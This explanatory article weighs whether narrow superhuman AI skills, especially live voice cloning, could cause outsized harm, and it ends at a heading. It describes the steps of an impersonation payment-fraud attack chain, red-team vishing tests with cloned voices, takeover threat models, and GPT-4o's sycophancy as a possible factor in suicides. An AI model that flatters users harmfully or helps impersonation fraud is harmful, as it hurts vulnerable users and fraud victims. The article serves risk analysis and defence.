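# Can one narrow superhuman AI capability cause outsized harm without general intelligence?

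## What would count as outsized harm from one narrow capability?

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one kind of task, such as playing chess or producing speech in a particular person's voice. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Debate about catastrophic harm from AI has centred on AGI, because a system that can plan and act in many fields might escape human control. Some writers think this focus hides a nearer danger. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in Transformer, an online publication about AI, predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Impersonation is a familiar candidate for such a capability. In the fraud covered by Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions,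 sources say* (2026), callers with an AI copy of a lawyer's voice helped to take €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank.

The prediction is hard to test as worded because "narrow", "superhuman" and "harm" can each mean several things. The same evidence may support the prediction under one definition and count against it under another.

### Narrowness and agency

A narrow AI system is one made for a single kind of task. A voice-cloning model, for example, produces new speech in a specific person's voice from a recorded sample. A narrow capability is skill at one kind of task. It may be all that a system can do, or it may be one strength of a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers legal questions. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AI ability, distinguishes performance (how well a system does a task compared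 with skilled adults) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). It classes AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems. It also notes that a general system may perform a few tasks at a much higher level than the rest. The claim that one narrow capability can cause outsized harm therefore covers capabilities in both narrow and general systems.

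Agency is a separate property. It is a system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an AI agent, even among leading companies. OpenAI emphasises independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools.

Intelligence, generality and autonomy don't always occur together in a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives AlphaFold as an example of a system with high intelligence in one domain but neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little of the other two. The document correctly describes both as easy to control, but that doesn't prevent misuse, because a thief could control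 such a tool just as easily as its owner. Similarly, Morris and colleagues observe that the risk from narrow systems of every level probably stems more from what people do than from the system.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use the term "mediated environment" for a setting where a system has effects only through people who interpret its output and act on it. A cloned voice on the telephone works this way. It can't access a bank account, so money moves only if somebody believes what they hear.

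Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same underlying model can have very different degrees of agency depending on the tools around it. A general-purpose model with a voice, a telephone line and an instruction to keep calling until someone pays has agency as well as the ability to imitate people. If that system committed fraud, it would not show that imitation alone was enough to cause the harm. Such mixed cases are likely to become more common because, according to the Singapore document, frontier systems have gained autonomy, generality and intelligence together.

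### Four ways to be superhuman

Morris and colleagues reserve "superhuman" for performance of higher quality than any human's. A chess app on an ordinary phone qualifies, since no grandmaster can expect to beat it. But a machine can also outdo people in other ways at a task, even if the quality of its work is no better than theirs.

A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers no more accurately than a careful clerk, but it is faster. A navigation app has the advantage of scale, since it can direct millions of drivers at once, while a passenger with a map can help only one. A translation app may translate a foreign menu less gracefully than a professional interpreter, but it is cheap enough to use when ordering lunch, which hardly anyone would hire an interpreter to do.

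Real-time impersonation means imitating a specific person's voice, face or both during a live conversation. A gifted human mimic might match the quality of a voice clone, but the clone could still be superhuman in how many people it can imitate, how many calls it can make and how little each call costs. Quality probably matters most when the aim is to deceive one well-placed person who knows the real voice. Cost and scale may matter more for thousands of small deceptions, because a method that usually fails can still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing. Speed is closer to a minimum requirement, since a long silence before every reply would spoil the conversation.

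Users may also get less out of a system than it is capable of. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most people struggled to write good prompts for it. Similarly, a perfect voice clone made in a laboratory is evidence of what the technology can do at its best, but a typical criminal may get much worse results.

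### Three measures of harm

Single-incident harm is the damage done by one event. Aggregate harm is the total damage from many separate events over a period, usually a year. The same total can have very different effects. One theft of €100 million may threaten a company's survival, while 100,000 thefts of €1,000 may never make the news even though they affect 100,000 households.

Indirect harm is damage to services or trust beyond the immediate loss. If banks stopped accepting telephone instructions because they could no longer trust a voice, customers who had never dealt with a fraudster would lose that service too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes harm that spills over to third parties straight away from second-order harm, which arises from the first consequences, as when mass unemployment leads to political instability.

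A large headline figure for these harms may mix several different measures. Money that a bank recovers, for instance, belongs in the amount taken but not in the final loss. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, splits the total into direct costs, indirect costs and the costs of defence. The UK Ministry of Defence requested the study after sceptics complained that earlier work hyped the problem. A contemporary summary, CircleID's *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), also separates what criminals earn from what victims lose, and gives lost consumer confidence as an example of an indirect cost.

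Chin uses "catastrophic" for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. No payment fraud comes near that, so using the same threshold for "outsized" would rule out impersonation before anyone looked at the evidence. A relative standard is more useful. Harm from a narrow capability is outsized if it is far larger than the same people could have caused without the capability, and large enough on at least one of the three measures to matter to a major institution or a country as well as to the individual victims.

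### Marginal harm and capability thresholds

The first half of that standard rests on marginal harm, which is harm beyond what would have happened without the AI capability:

marginal harm = harm with the capability − harm without it

The second term is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, and many estimates get it wrong. Suppose that telephone fraudsters steal €100 million in one year. The next year, after voice cloning becomes available, they steal €120 million, of which €70 million involves a cloned voice. These figures are consistent with very different amounts of marginal harm. If nothing else has changed, the marginal harm is €20 million, and most of the €70 million comes from criminals who merely switched tools. But if better checks at the banks would otherwise have cut the total to €60 million, the marginal harm is €60 million.

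*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a procedure for assessing the additional risk from general-purpose models that anyone can download. An analyst first identifies the threat and establishes what risk and defences already exist without such models. The analyst then presents evidence of additional risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse, including one about voice-cloning scams, and judged the analysis in six to be incomplete. The dangers may still be real, but those six studies did not by themselves demonstrate an increase in risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already cheap and available.

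Whether a capability counts as causing outsized harm can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists several baselines that AI developers use, among them human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. It warns that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in danger. For example, each new voice-cloning tool might add almost nothing to the one before, even though the tools together have changed what a criminal can do. The fair comparison is therefore with a world that has the same criminals, telephones and banks but lacks the AI capability altogether.

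A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Testers may check whether a model has reached it by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI tool improves a person's performance at a harmful task. Ziosi and colleagues stress that such thresholds use ability as a stand-in for risk. US aviation instead has a standard for the probability of failure, under which a fault that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold usually has no comparable figure, and it often leaves out circumstances outside the model, such as who the attackers are.

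Thresholds can also favour one measure of harm over another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces criteria from a developer's framework that require a harm to be severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have used older tools to cause it at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker. A crime that people could already commit, but only slowly or expensively, can therefore still count. The harm must also be immediate or irremediable, which fits one enormous theft better than many small thefts over a year.

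### A strong and a weak version of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that the capability is enough by itself. Someone still has to use a voice-cloning model, for example, because it has no agency and won't make calls on its own. But once someone does, very large harm follows without any other scarce skill, accomplice or access. In the weak version, people supply every other step, but most of the harm would not happen if the same people had the same plans without the capability.

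Neither the strong nor the weak version requires a machine with bad intentions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes far more extreme outcomes, makes the general point that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. But the two versions are easy to confuse. The Transformer essay argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough for disaster, which sounds like the strong version. Its main example, however, is a malicious expert who uses a powerful biological model to develop a weapon. This is the weak version, or close to it, because the person supplies the motive and much of the knowledge.

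Frequent failures at steps where the AI capability doesn't help would be evidence against the strong version, but not the weak one. The weak version would be in doubt if criminals without AI did just as well.

### A payment fraud as an attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of steps needed to commit a crime, from choosing a target to keeping the proceeds. One example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a company's payment. The criminal may also use phone or video calls. This is a form of social engineering, which means getting money, information or access by deceiving people rather than by breaking software. The attack chain for this fraud has six steps.

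1. Choose a target. The criminals look for an organisation that makes large payments and for a person there who can approve one.
2. Build a pretext. They prepare a story that makes an unusual payment seem reasonable, such as a confidential purchase of another company.
3. Make contact. A message or call reaches the employee, apparently from someone with the authority to ask.
4. Persuade. The employee hesitates, asks questions or wants to hear the request from the executive in person, and the criminals have to overcome the doubt.
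5. Receive the payment. The money arrives in an account that the criminals can use, which may belong to a money mule, a person whose account takes in stolen money and passes it on.
6. Launder it. The criminals move the money onward until banks cannot easily recall it and investigators cannot easily connect it to them.

Live impersonation enters at the third step, where a familiar voice or face can serve as proof of identity. It helps most at the fourth because, unlike an email carrying the same false request, it lets an attacker reply in the executive's voice while the employee is deciding. A person or a language model still has to choose what the voice says, and a language model that did so would be contributing a second capability.

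The other steps require more than skill at imitating a voice, which does not reveal who can approve a payment or supply a bank account to receive one. The strong version of the claim holds only if a criminal can complete the fifth and sixth steps without anything else that is hard to obtain. The weak version can hold even if people handle those steps, provided that persuasion was the main obstacle. An experiment in which listeners mistake a clone for the real speaker is evidence about the third and fourth steps, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions against extrapolating from one step to a whole pathway.

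The added harm from a narrow capability therefore depends largely on whether it improves the limiting step, the one whose capacity sets the total damage. If a criminal group can persuade more employees to send money than it has accounts to receive it, a better voice clone adds little until the group finds more accounts. But if the group has unused accounts because employees keep refusing to pay, a better clone could raise losses immediately.

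## Why might one capability be enough, and why might it not?

Most general arguments about whether one capability can be enough come from writing about AI systems that take over the world, and they rarely involve payment fraud. They are still relevant to it, but an assumption that is safe to make about a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people in nearly every field) may be false for a model that can only copy voices.

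### Using one strength to gain others

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on what he called cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists six: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI system needn't start with all of them. One very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked, and one very good at manipulation might win the support of people who could do the rest.

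Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A voice model that beat every human mimic would still have to manipulate people more effectively than all the world's advertisers, politicians and fraudsters combined to meet this standard for manipulation.

The premise most open to doubt is that one capability can be used to gain others. Skill at AI research can easily be used this way because it produces better AI, whereas a voice model produces only speech. A criminal can spend money from voice fraud on programmers and bank accounts, but the same is true of money stolen by any other method.

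Even a large gain in general ability may not bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size let humans dominate other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not dominant.

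According to the summary, Bostrom also thought that strength in only a few narrow areas could eventually be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But this applies to a "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated actor that, unlike a fraudster, has no opponents.

### How much ability is dangerous

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) argues that superintelligence is worrying because it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires, and that a system with those abilities would be just as worrying even if it were poor at everything else. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities and offers three candidates: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

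Sotala also considers outcomes short of world domination. An AI system has a "major strategic advantage" if it can pose a catastrophic risk to society, which Sotala defines as serious damage on a global scale with ten million or more deaths. The level of ability needed for this isn't fixed. For example, how skilled in biological warfare a system must be to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are.

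The necessary ability may not even be superhuman. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. But that person is dangerous because they have access to the weapons, and the argument from crucial capabilities is weakest on the question of access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds the missing condition that a narrow capability can become consequential when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. A phone call to a company's treasurer in a cloned voice meets that condition if the treasurer can release a large payment on the basis of a call.

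The abstract of the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, places crucial capabilities anywhere on the path from near-term "narrow AI" to superintelligence. But the chapter is mainly about systems with general intelligence, which might themselves decide to turn against humanity. It therefore supports concerns about a general system with one outstanding skill more than concerns about a thief using a voice model.

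### Abilities that arrive early

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* (2023) noted that he did not elaborate. His forecast is about the order in which abilities will appear, so it supports the claim of outsized harm only if a superhuman persuader could also talk people into doing something very damaging. The danger may not be deliberate. The introduction to a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), reports that accidental persuasion by AI worries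 Altman more than an intentional takeover.

Superhuman persuasion could plausibly come early. Developers can collect a lot of feedback on what persuades people, and a system can practise on one person without modelling much of the wider world. Human psychology also changes slowly, so old training data stays useful.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict the opposite, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think chance affects the outcome so much that skilled people are already close to the limit. They also distrust experiments in which participants lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one study, for example, participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

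Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience. This could be a large exception for fraud, since an AI caller that never tires can deceive more people without being more persuasive.

Impersonation may also fall outside Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. An employee who sends money on the apparent orders of the finance director thinks they are doing their job. They are mistaken about who is speaking, but they have not agreed to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can far outperform people at the few tasks where human limitations are severe, such as chess. Copying another person's exact voice could well be such a task, since every human mimic has only one vocal tract.

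The Transformer essay argues more broadly from the uneven progress of AI. Models have become superhuman in some areas while lagging well behind people in others, so if this continues, they may become superhuman early in a dangerous area. The essay lists harms that are already visible, including the upheaval in translators' work and the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which may have played a significant role in several suicides. It grants that these harms are not yet as large as the ones that dominate debates about catastrophe.

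The essay predicts that the first system to cause very large harm through a superhuman skill will be "mediocre everywhere else". This is the least secure part of its prediction. The description fits a voice-cloning model well but not a frontier model, so that first system may be good at many other things too.

### Missing skills as a ceiling

The simplest argument against sufficiency is that a real attack needs many skills, and the ones an AI system lacks limit what it can do. Suppose that a crime has *n* steps, that all of them have to work, and that step *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* independently of the others. The probability that an attempt succeeds is then

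P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If there are six steps and each works half the time, about 1.6% of attempts succeed. A machine that never failed at one of the steps would raise this only to about 3.1%. Perfecting a step that people complete with probability *p* multiplies the success rate by 1/*p*. The gain can't be more than twofold if people already succeed at that step half the time, but it could be a hundredfold if they succeed once in a hundred attempts.

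This ceiling applies to each attempt, so total losses could still grow far more than the success rate if AI made calls much cheaper.

Another weakness is the assumption that missing skills can't be acquired. Criminals can hire accomplices or use other software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow. If a criminal needed several such abilities but could easily buy the ones they lacked, that would count against only the strong version of the claim.

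Phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access, can involve several steps. The attacker may search social media, pick out targets, write personal messages and then exploit the compromised accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and that a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it is for marketing or theft. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, for example in email filters and browsers.

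### Institutions that adapt

In the discussion under the reading group's summary of Bostrom, one participant imagined an AI that could only trade shares but did it well enough to gain a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut its stock markets before letting that happen, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to buy them in person, on paper. This would stop the AI, though losing electronic trading would itself be a large indirect harm.

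Narayanan and Kapoor give the general argument for adaptation. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and think that institutions can keep capability from turning into power. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to reorganise their buildings and workforce.

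But in a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws on a scale no human could match. It has been freely available for years, and it became a core tool of defence because companies could run it on their own systems and fix what it found. But during the adjustment, they write, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

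The precedent may not carry over to impersonation. A bank can run a flaw-finding program on its own software and repair the flaws, but running a voice-cloning model does not by itself make employees better at recognizing fake voices. Cloned voices might help train staff or build detectors, but the stronger remedy is probably to stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. The premise that institutions adapt is therefore weakest on timing. Even if every bank eventually changed its procedures, criminals could take a great deal of money from the slow ones first.

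### Whether the worst outcomes need agency

A voice-cloning model will not resist being switched off or plan to acquire more computers. The Transformer essay argues that narrow systems are dangerous, but for this reason it concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead treats risk as a matter of degree, generally increasing with autonomy, generality and intelligence in a particular domain.

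The argument that a narrow AI system can't do outsized harm because it lacks agency holds when nobody is directing the system. But people can supply the agency themselves. A criminal group using an AI to impersonate someone can choose the target, decide when to call and change the plan if something goes wrong. One person can supervise only so many deceptions at once, though. An AI agent that ran the calls would ease that limit, but the system would then have agency as well as the ability to impersonate people.

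In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) writes that the conventional picture of a sudden catastrophe "equally holds" for narrow systems with extremely dangerous and uncontrollable capabilities. She ties existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, to AGI and superintelligence, but explains that she chose these terms to follow influential researchers and AI companies. Her terminology is therefore no evidence that a narrow system can't cause a catastrophe. Her claim about narrow systems isn't evidence that a voice model could cause one, though, because it applies only to systems whose capabilities are uncontrollable.

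### Many lesser harms together

The arguments so far concern harm that one capability causes fairly directly. Kasirzadeh also proposes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She imagines a 2035 in which six problems are growing: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Manipulators use convincing deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of people) to sway elections and stir up unrest. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then triggers the collapse.

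Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm; these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts; and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. For two harms A and B, the claim about interaction is that

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

where H is the amount of harm. Social engineering appears in this model as one form of AI-assisted cyberattack. Bales suggests that one kind of harm can make another worse by using up society's capacity to respond, much as Covid at its peak left the UK's health systems with little to spare. False information might also make it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

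Bales's scenario assumes that no insatiable AI will exist to seize the world's resources, and Bales aims only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to explore. Bales deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers, and notes that interactions can also reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. A spectacular impersonation fraud could likewise reduce harm if it frightened other companies into better checks.

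Neither model shows that one capability is enough, because both depend on many harms at once. They do suggest that impersonation could matter more than fraud losses indicate, if it also weakened trust in genuine calls and recordings. This is hard to test. Kasirzadeh lists the early warning signs of an approaching threshold among the open questions, and without them a series of manageable frauds looks much the same whether or not it is leading to something worse.

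Narayanan and Kapoor agree that gradual, society-wide harms deserve more attention than sudden catastrophe, but unlike Kasirzadeh, they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. They also put less weight on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, and more on ordinary businesses and institutions using AI to advance their own interests.

### Predictions about fraud

Fraud records can help show whether the difficulty of impersonation kept losses down, though they can't show whether an AI system could take over the world. If impersonation was the obstacle, losses should have risen faster once good imitation became cheap, especially in frauds where a familiar voice or face is the main check. If a lack of other skills or good defences limited losses instead, they should have stayed close to their earlier path while the technology improved. If frauds that involve no imitation rose just as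 steeply, that would suggest another cause, such as the growth of online payments.

The largest thefts are another test. A capability that defeats checks that used to stop impostors should eventually lead to larger thefts than any human impostor managed. If the other steps in a theft limit how much can be stolen, the records set without AI should be hard to beat. A single new record would be weak evidence, though, because the record can only rise as cases accumulate, and inflation makes payments larger.

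The most direct comparison is between frauds that used AI imitation and otherwise similar frauds in which a person did the impersonation. If the AI frauds succeed more often or take more money, that would support the weak version of the claim. If they do no better, criminals may only have changed tools, although a cheaper tool could still increase the number of frauds. A fair comparison must include failed attempts, which victims have less reason to report and newspapers less reason to cover.

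## How well can AI imitate a particular person live?

These predictions depend on AI imitating a particular person well enough to deceive someone who can talk back. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers judging short recordings. A live call is harder for the technology, which has to keep up with the conversation, but the victim may be easier to fool than a volunteer because they have no particular reason to expect a fake.

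### How voice cloning works

A voice-cloning system has two main parts. An encoder turns a recorded sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice separately from the words. A generator uses the embedding to produce new speech in that voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) divides the generator into an acoustic model, which works out how the sound should vary over time, and a vocoder, which turns the result into audio.

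Embeddings also let researchers measure how alike two voices are. If *a* and *b* are the embeddings of two voices, a common measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two voice embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and can fall as low as −1. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used embeddings of 192 numbers to find the closest sound-alike for each of 220 speakers. The average similarity of the pairs was 0.6.

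Voice clones don't reproduce everything about a speaker. Sun and colleagues explain that generators trained to keep their average error low tend to drift towards typical speech, so a clone can sound human while losing some of what made the voice distinctive. A clone may also pronounce common words correctly but slip into a different accent on a rare one.

### Why delay matters in conversation

Text-to-speech systems generate speech from written words, while voice conversion takes a person's speech and replaces the sound of the voice, keeping the words and timing. When someone talks into a microphone, the listener hears the same sentence in the voice of, say, the finance director.

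The difference matters because people reply to each other quickly. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) reports that the usual gap between speakers in English is about a quarter of a second. In the 200 video calls it recorded between volunteers and AI agents, the agents took an average of 3.79 seconds to respond. Each agent had to transcribe what the person said, compose an answer with a language model and convert it to speech.

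Voice conversion avoids most of this delay because a human caller does the listening and thinking. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) puts the delay of current live systems below a tenth of a second. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) says conversion suits impersonation in conversation partly because it can preserve the caller's natural pauses and phrasing.

The security company NCC Group tried live voice imitation on organisations that had hired it to test their defences. In *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, which the company released in September 2025, Alobera, López and Lasa explain that text-to-speech was unsatisfactory because a caller had to either play prepared sentences, which fail as soon as the other person says something unexpected, or type each reply, which leaves an unnatural silence. They instead built a live voice converter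 using a few minutes of public recordings of the target, and a basic version ran on a laptop.

### Live face replacement

Face replacement works similarly to voice conversion. Software tracks the movements of the person in front of the camera, generates another person's face with the same pose and expression, and blends it into each frame before the picture reaches the call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) notes that some public tools can do this from a single photograph. The picture may flicker, or the face may lose its likeness when the head turns far or a hand passes in front of it.

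Asking callers to move may expose these faults. Firc and colleagues recorded 108 live sessions in which six people appeared either as themselves or with somebody else's face, and ran a detector on the video. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged over a series of requested movements. But covering part of the face made fakes from one of the two face-swapping tools harder to detect, possibly because that tool had a feature for handling objects in front of the face.

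Faking a face and a voice together is harder than faking either alone, because the two have to stay synchronised. Alobera and colleagues had not found a live system that did both at the quality of their voice converter, but they expected one to follow.

### Whether a clone passes for the real speaker

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes sounding like the right person from sounding human. Barrington and colleagues tested the two separately, using voice clones that a commercial service had made from two short recordings of each speaker.

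In the identity experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two similar-sounding people. Listeners therefore accepted a clone as the original speaker much more often than they accepted a natural sound-alike, but less often than they accepted a second real clip of that speaker.

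Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

The identity result is more relevant to fraud, since an employee who hears the finance director probably isn't wondering about AI. But the listeners were comparing each clone with a stranger they had heard seconds earlier, and someone who has worked with the director for ten years might notice more. The little evidence about familiar voices isn't reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies, including one that used the voice of a professor whom the participants knew. The participants recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time.

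### What 60% accuracy means

Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues correctly called 60.8% of the cloned voices artificial, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a listener who called every clip artificial would score 100% on the clones. The listeners also called 32.6% of the real voices artificial, and their average accuracy over both kinds of clip was 64.1%.

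Suppose that a listener truly recognises a fraction *k* of the clips and tosses a coin for the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 64.1% gives *k* = 0.28, which means the listeners did about as well as someone who could classify 28% of the clips and guessed on the rest.

A person with these error rates would be very poor at detecting cloned voices on ordinary phone calls. If one call in 1,000 used a clone, they would suspect about 326 of the 999 genuine callers and still have a 39% chance of missing the fake one.

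Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less ability to tell the difference. Fifty listeners judged 40 human voices and their 40 clones, and called 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones human. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 72% and 70%. The researchers measured discrimination with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

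where *H* is the share of human voices that listeners called human, *F* is the share of artificial voices that they called human, and *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who can't tell the two apart has a d′ of zero. The averages in the two experiments were 0.10 and 0.13, compared with about 0.7 for the average results of Barrington and colleagues.

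The lower scores may partly reflect how Lavan and colleagues prepared the clips. They removed breaths and background noise from both the human and artificial recordings, and regenerated any clone with an obvious fault. A fraudster can do the same for a voicemail, but can't regenerate a bad sentence during a live call.

### Larger and newer studies

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies and 86,155 participants. People identified deepfakes with 55.5% accuracy across all media, and did best on audio, at 62%.

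Müller and Choong's own study used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on speech from 138 systems. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. This comparison may understate how much cloning has improved, because the newer game included many older kinds of system. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. They were also more suspicious of real speech than players in 2021, correctly identifying 64.1% of it, down from 72.7%. This could be an early sign of the indirect harm that deepfakes do to trust, although the players chose to take part and knew they were looking for fakes.

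Practice helps people detect artificial speech a little. Müller and Choong's players, who were told the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 experiment, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not improve their judgments.

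How well people detect fake videos varies with the quality of the fakes. Viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) recognised 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos, and were equally confident about both. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) found that 110 viewers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Overconfident viewers may see no need to check further.

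*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* provides a rare test of AI in live video calls. Afterwards, 80.5% of the participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to a machine, most often because of unnatural movement or tone of voice. The question assumed that they had noticed at some point, which may have led some to overstate how quickly they did. More importantly, the agents used stock characters and ran the whole conversation themselves. A fraudster using voice conversion and face replacement would supply natural timing and movement, but would also have to resemble someone the victim knows. No comparable experiment tests that combination.

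### From short clips to urgent calls

Laboratory studies differ from real fraud in ways that could make them overstate or understate how often people are fooled. Participants usually know that some clips are fake and give the voice their full attention. Barrington and colleagues think people are more likely to be fooled in real life, where they are less attentive. A telephone line also removes some of the detail that might expose a cloned voice.

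Other differences between listening tests and real calls favour the victim. The average clip in the study by Barrington and colleagues lasted about five seconds, while a fraudulent call may last several minutes. Their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. Unlike a listener in a test, an employee can also hang up and ring the director back.

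The effect of pressure is uncertain. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and found that the task did not generally impair their judgment. But a memory task in a laboratory is very different from a call warning that a deal will collapse unless money is sent within the hour. Even correct suspicions may not be enough to protect people, since *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often went along with telephone scams despite voicing doubts.

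In their own experiment, Bhatti and colleagues used scam scripts, including a false warning from a bank. The 22 participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. However, the sample was tiny, and the artificial voices did not imitate specific people.

NCC Group's tests are closer to a real attack. Alobera and colleagues report that employees who received calls from testers using cloned voices gave out confidential information, reset passwords and changed email addresses. This is good evidence that live impersonation can work outside a laboratory, but the report doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so we can't tell how often it works. The testers also made a familiar telephone number appear on the victim's screen, and there was no comparison group of calls without a cloned voice, so some employees might have done the same for a confident stranger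 whose call showed the right number.

### How well machines detect fakes

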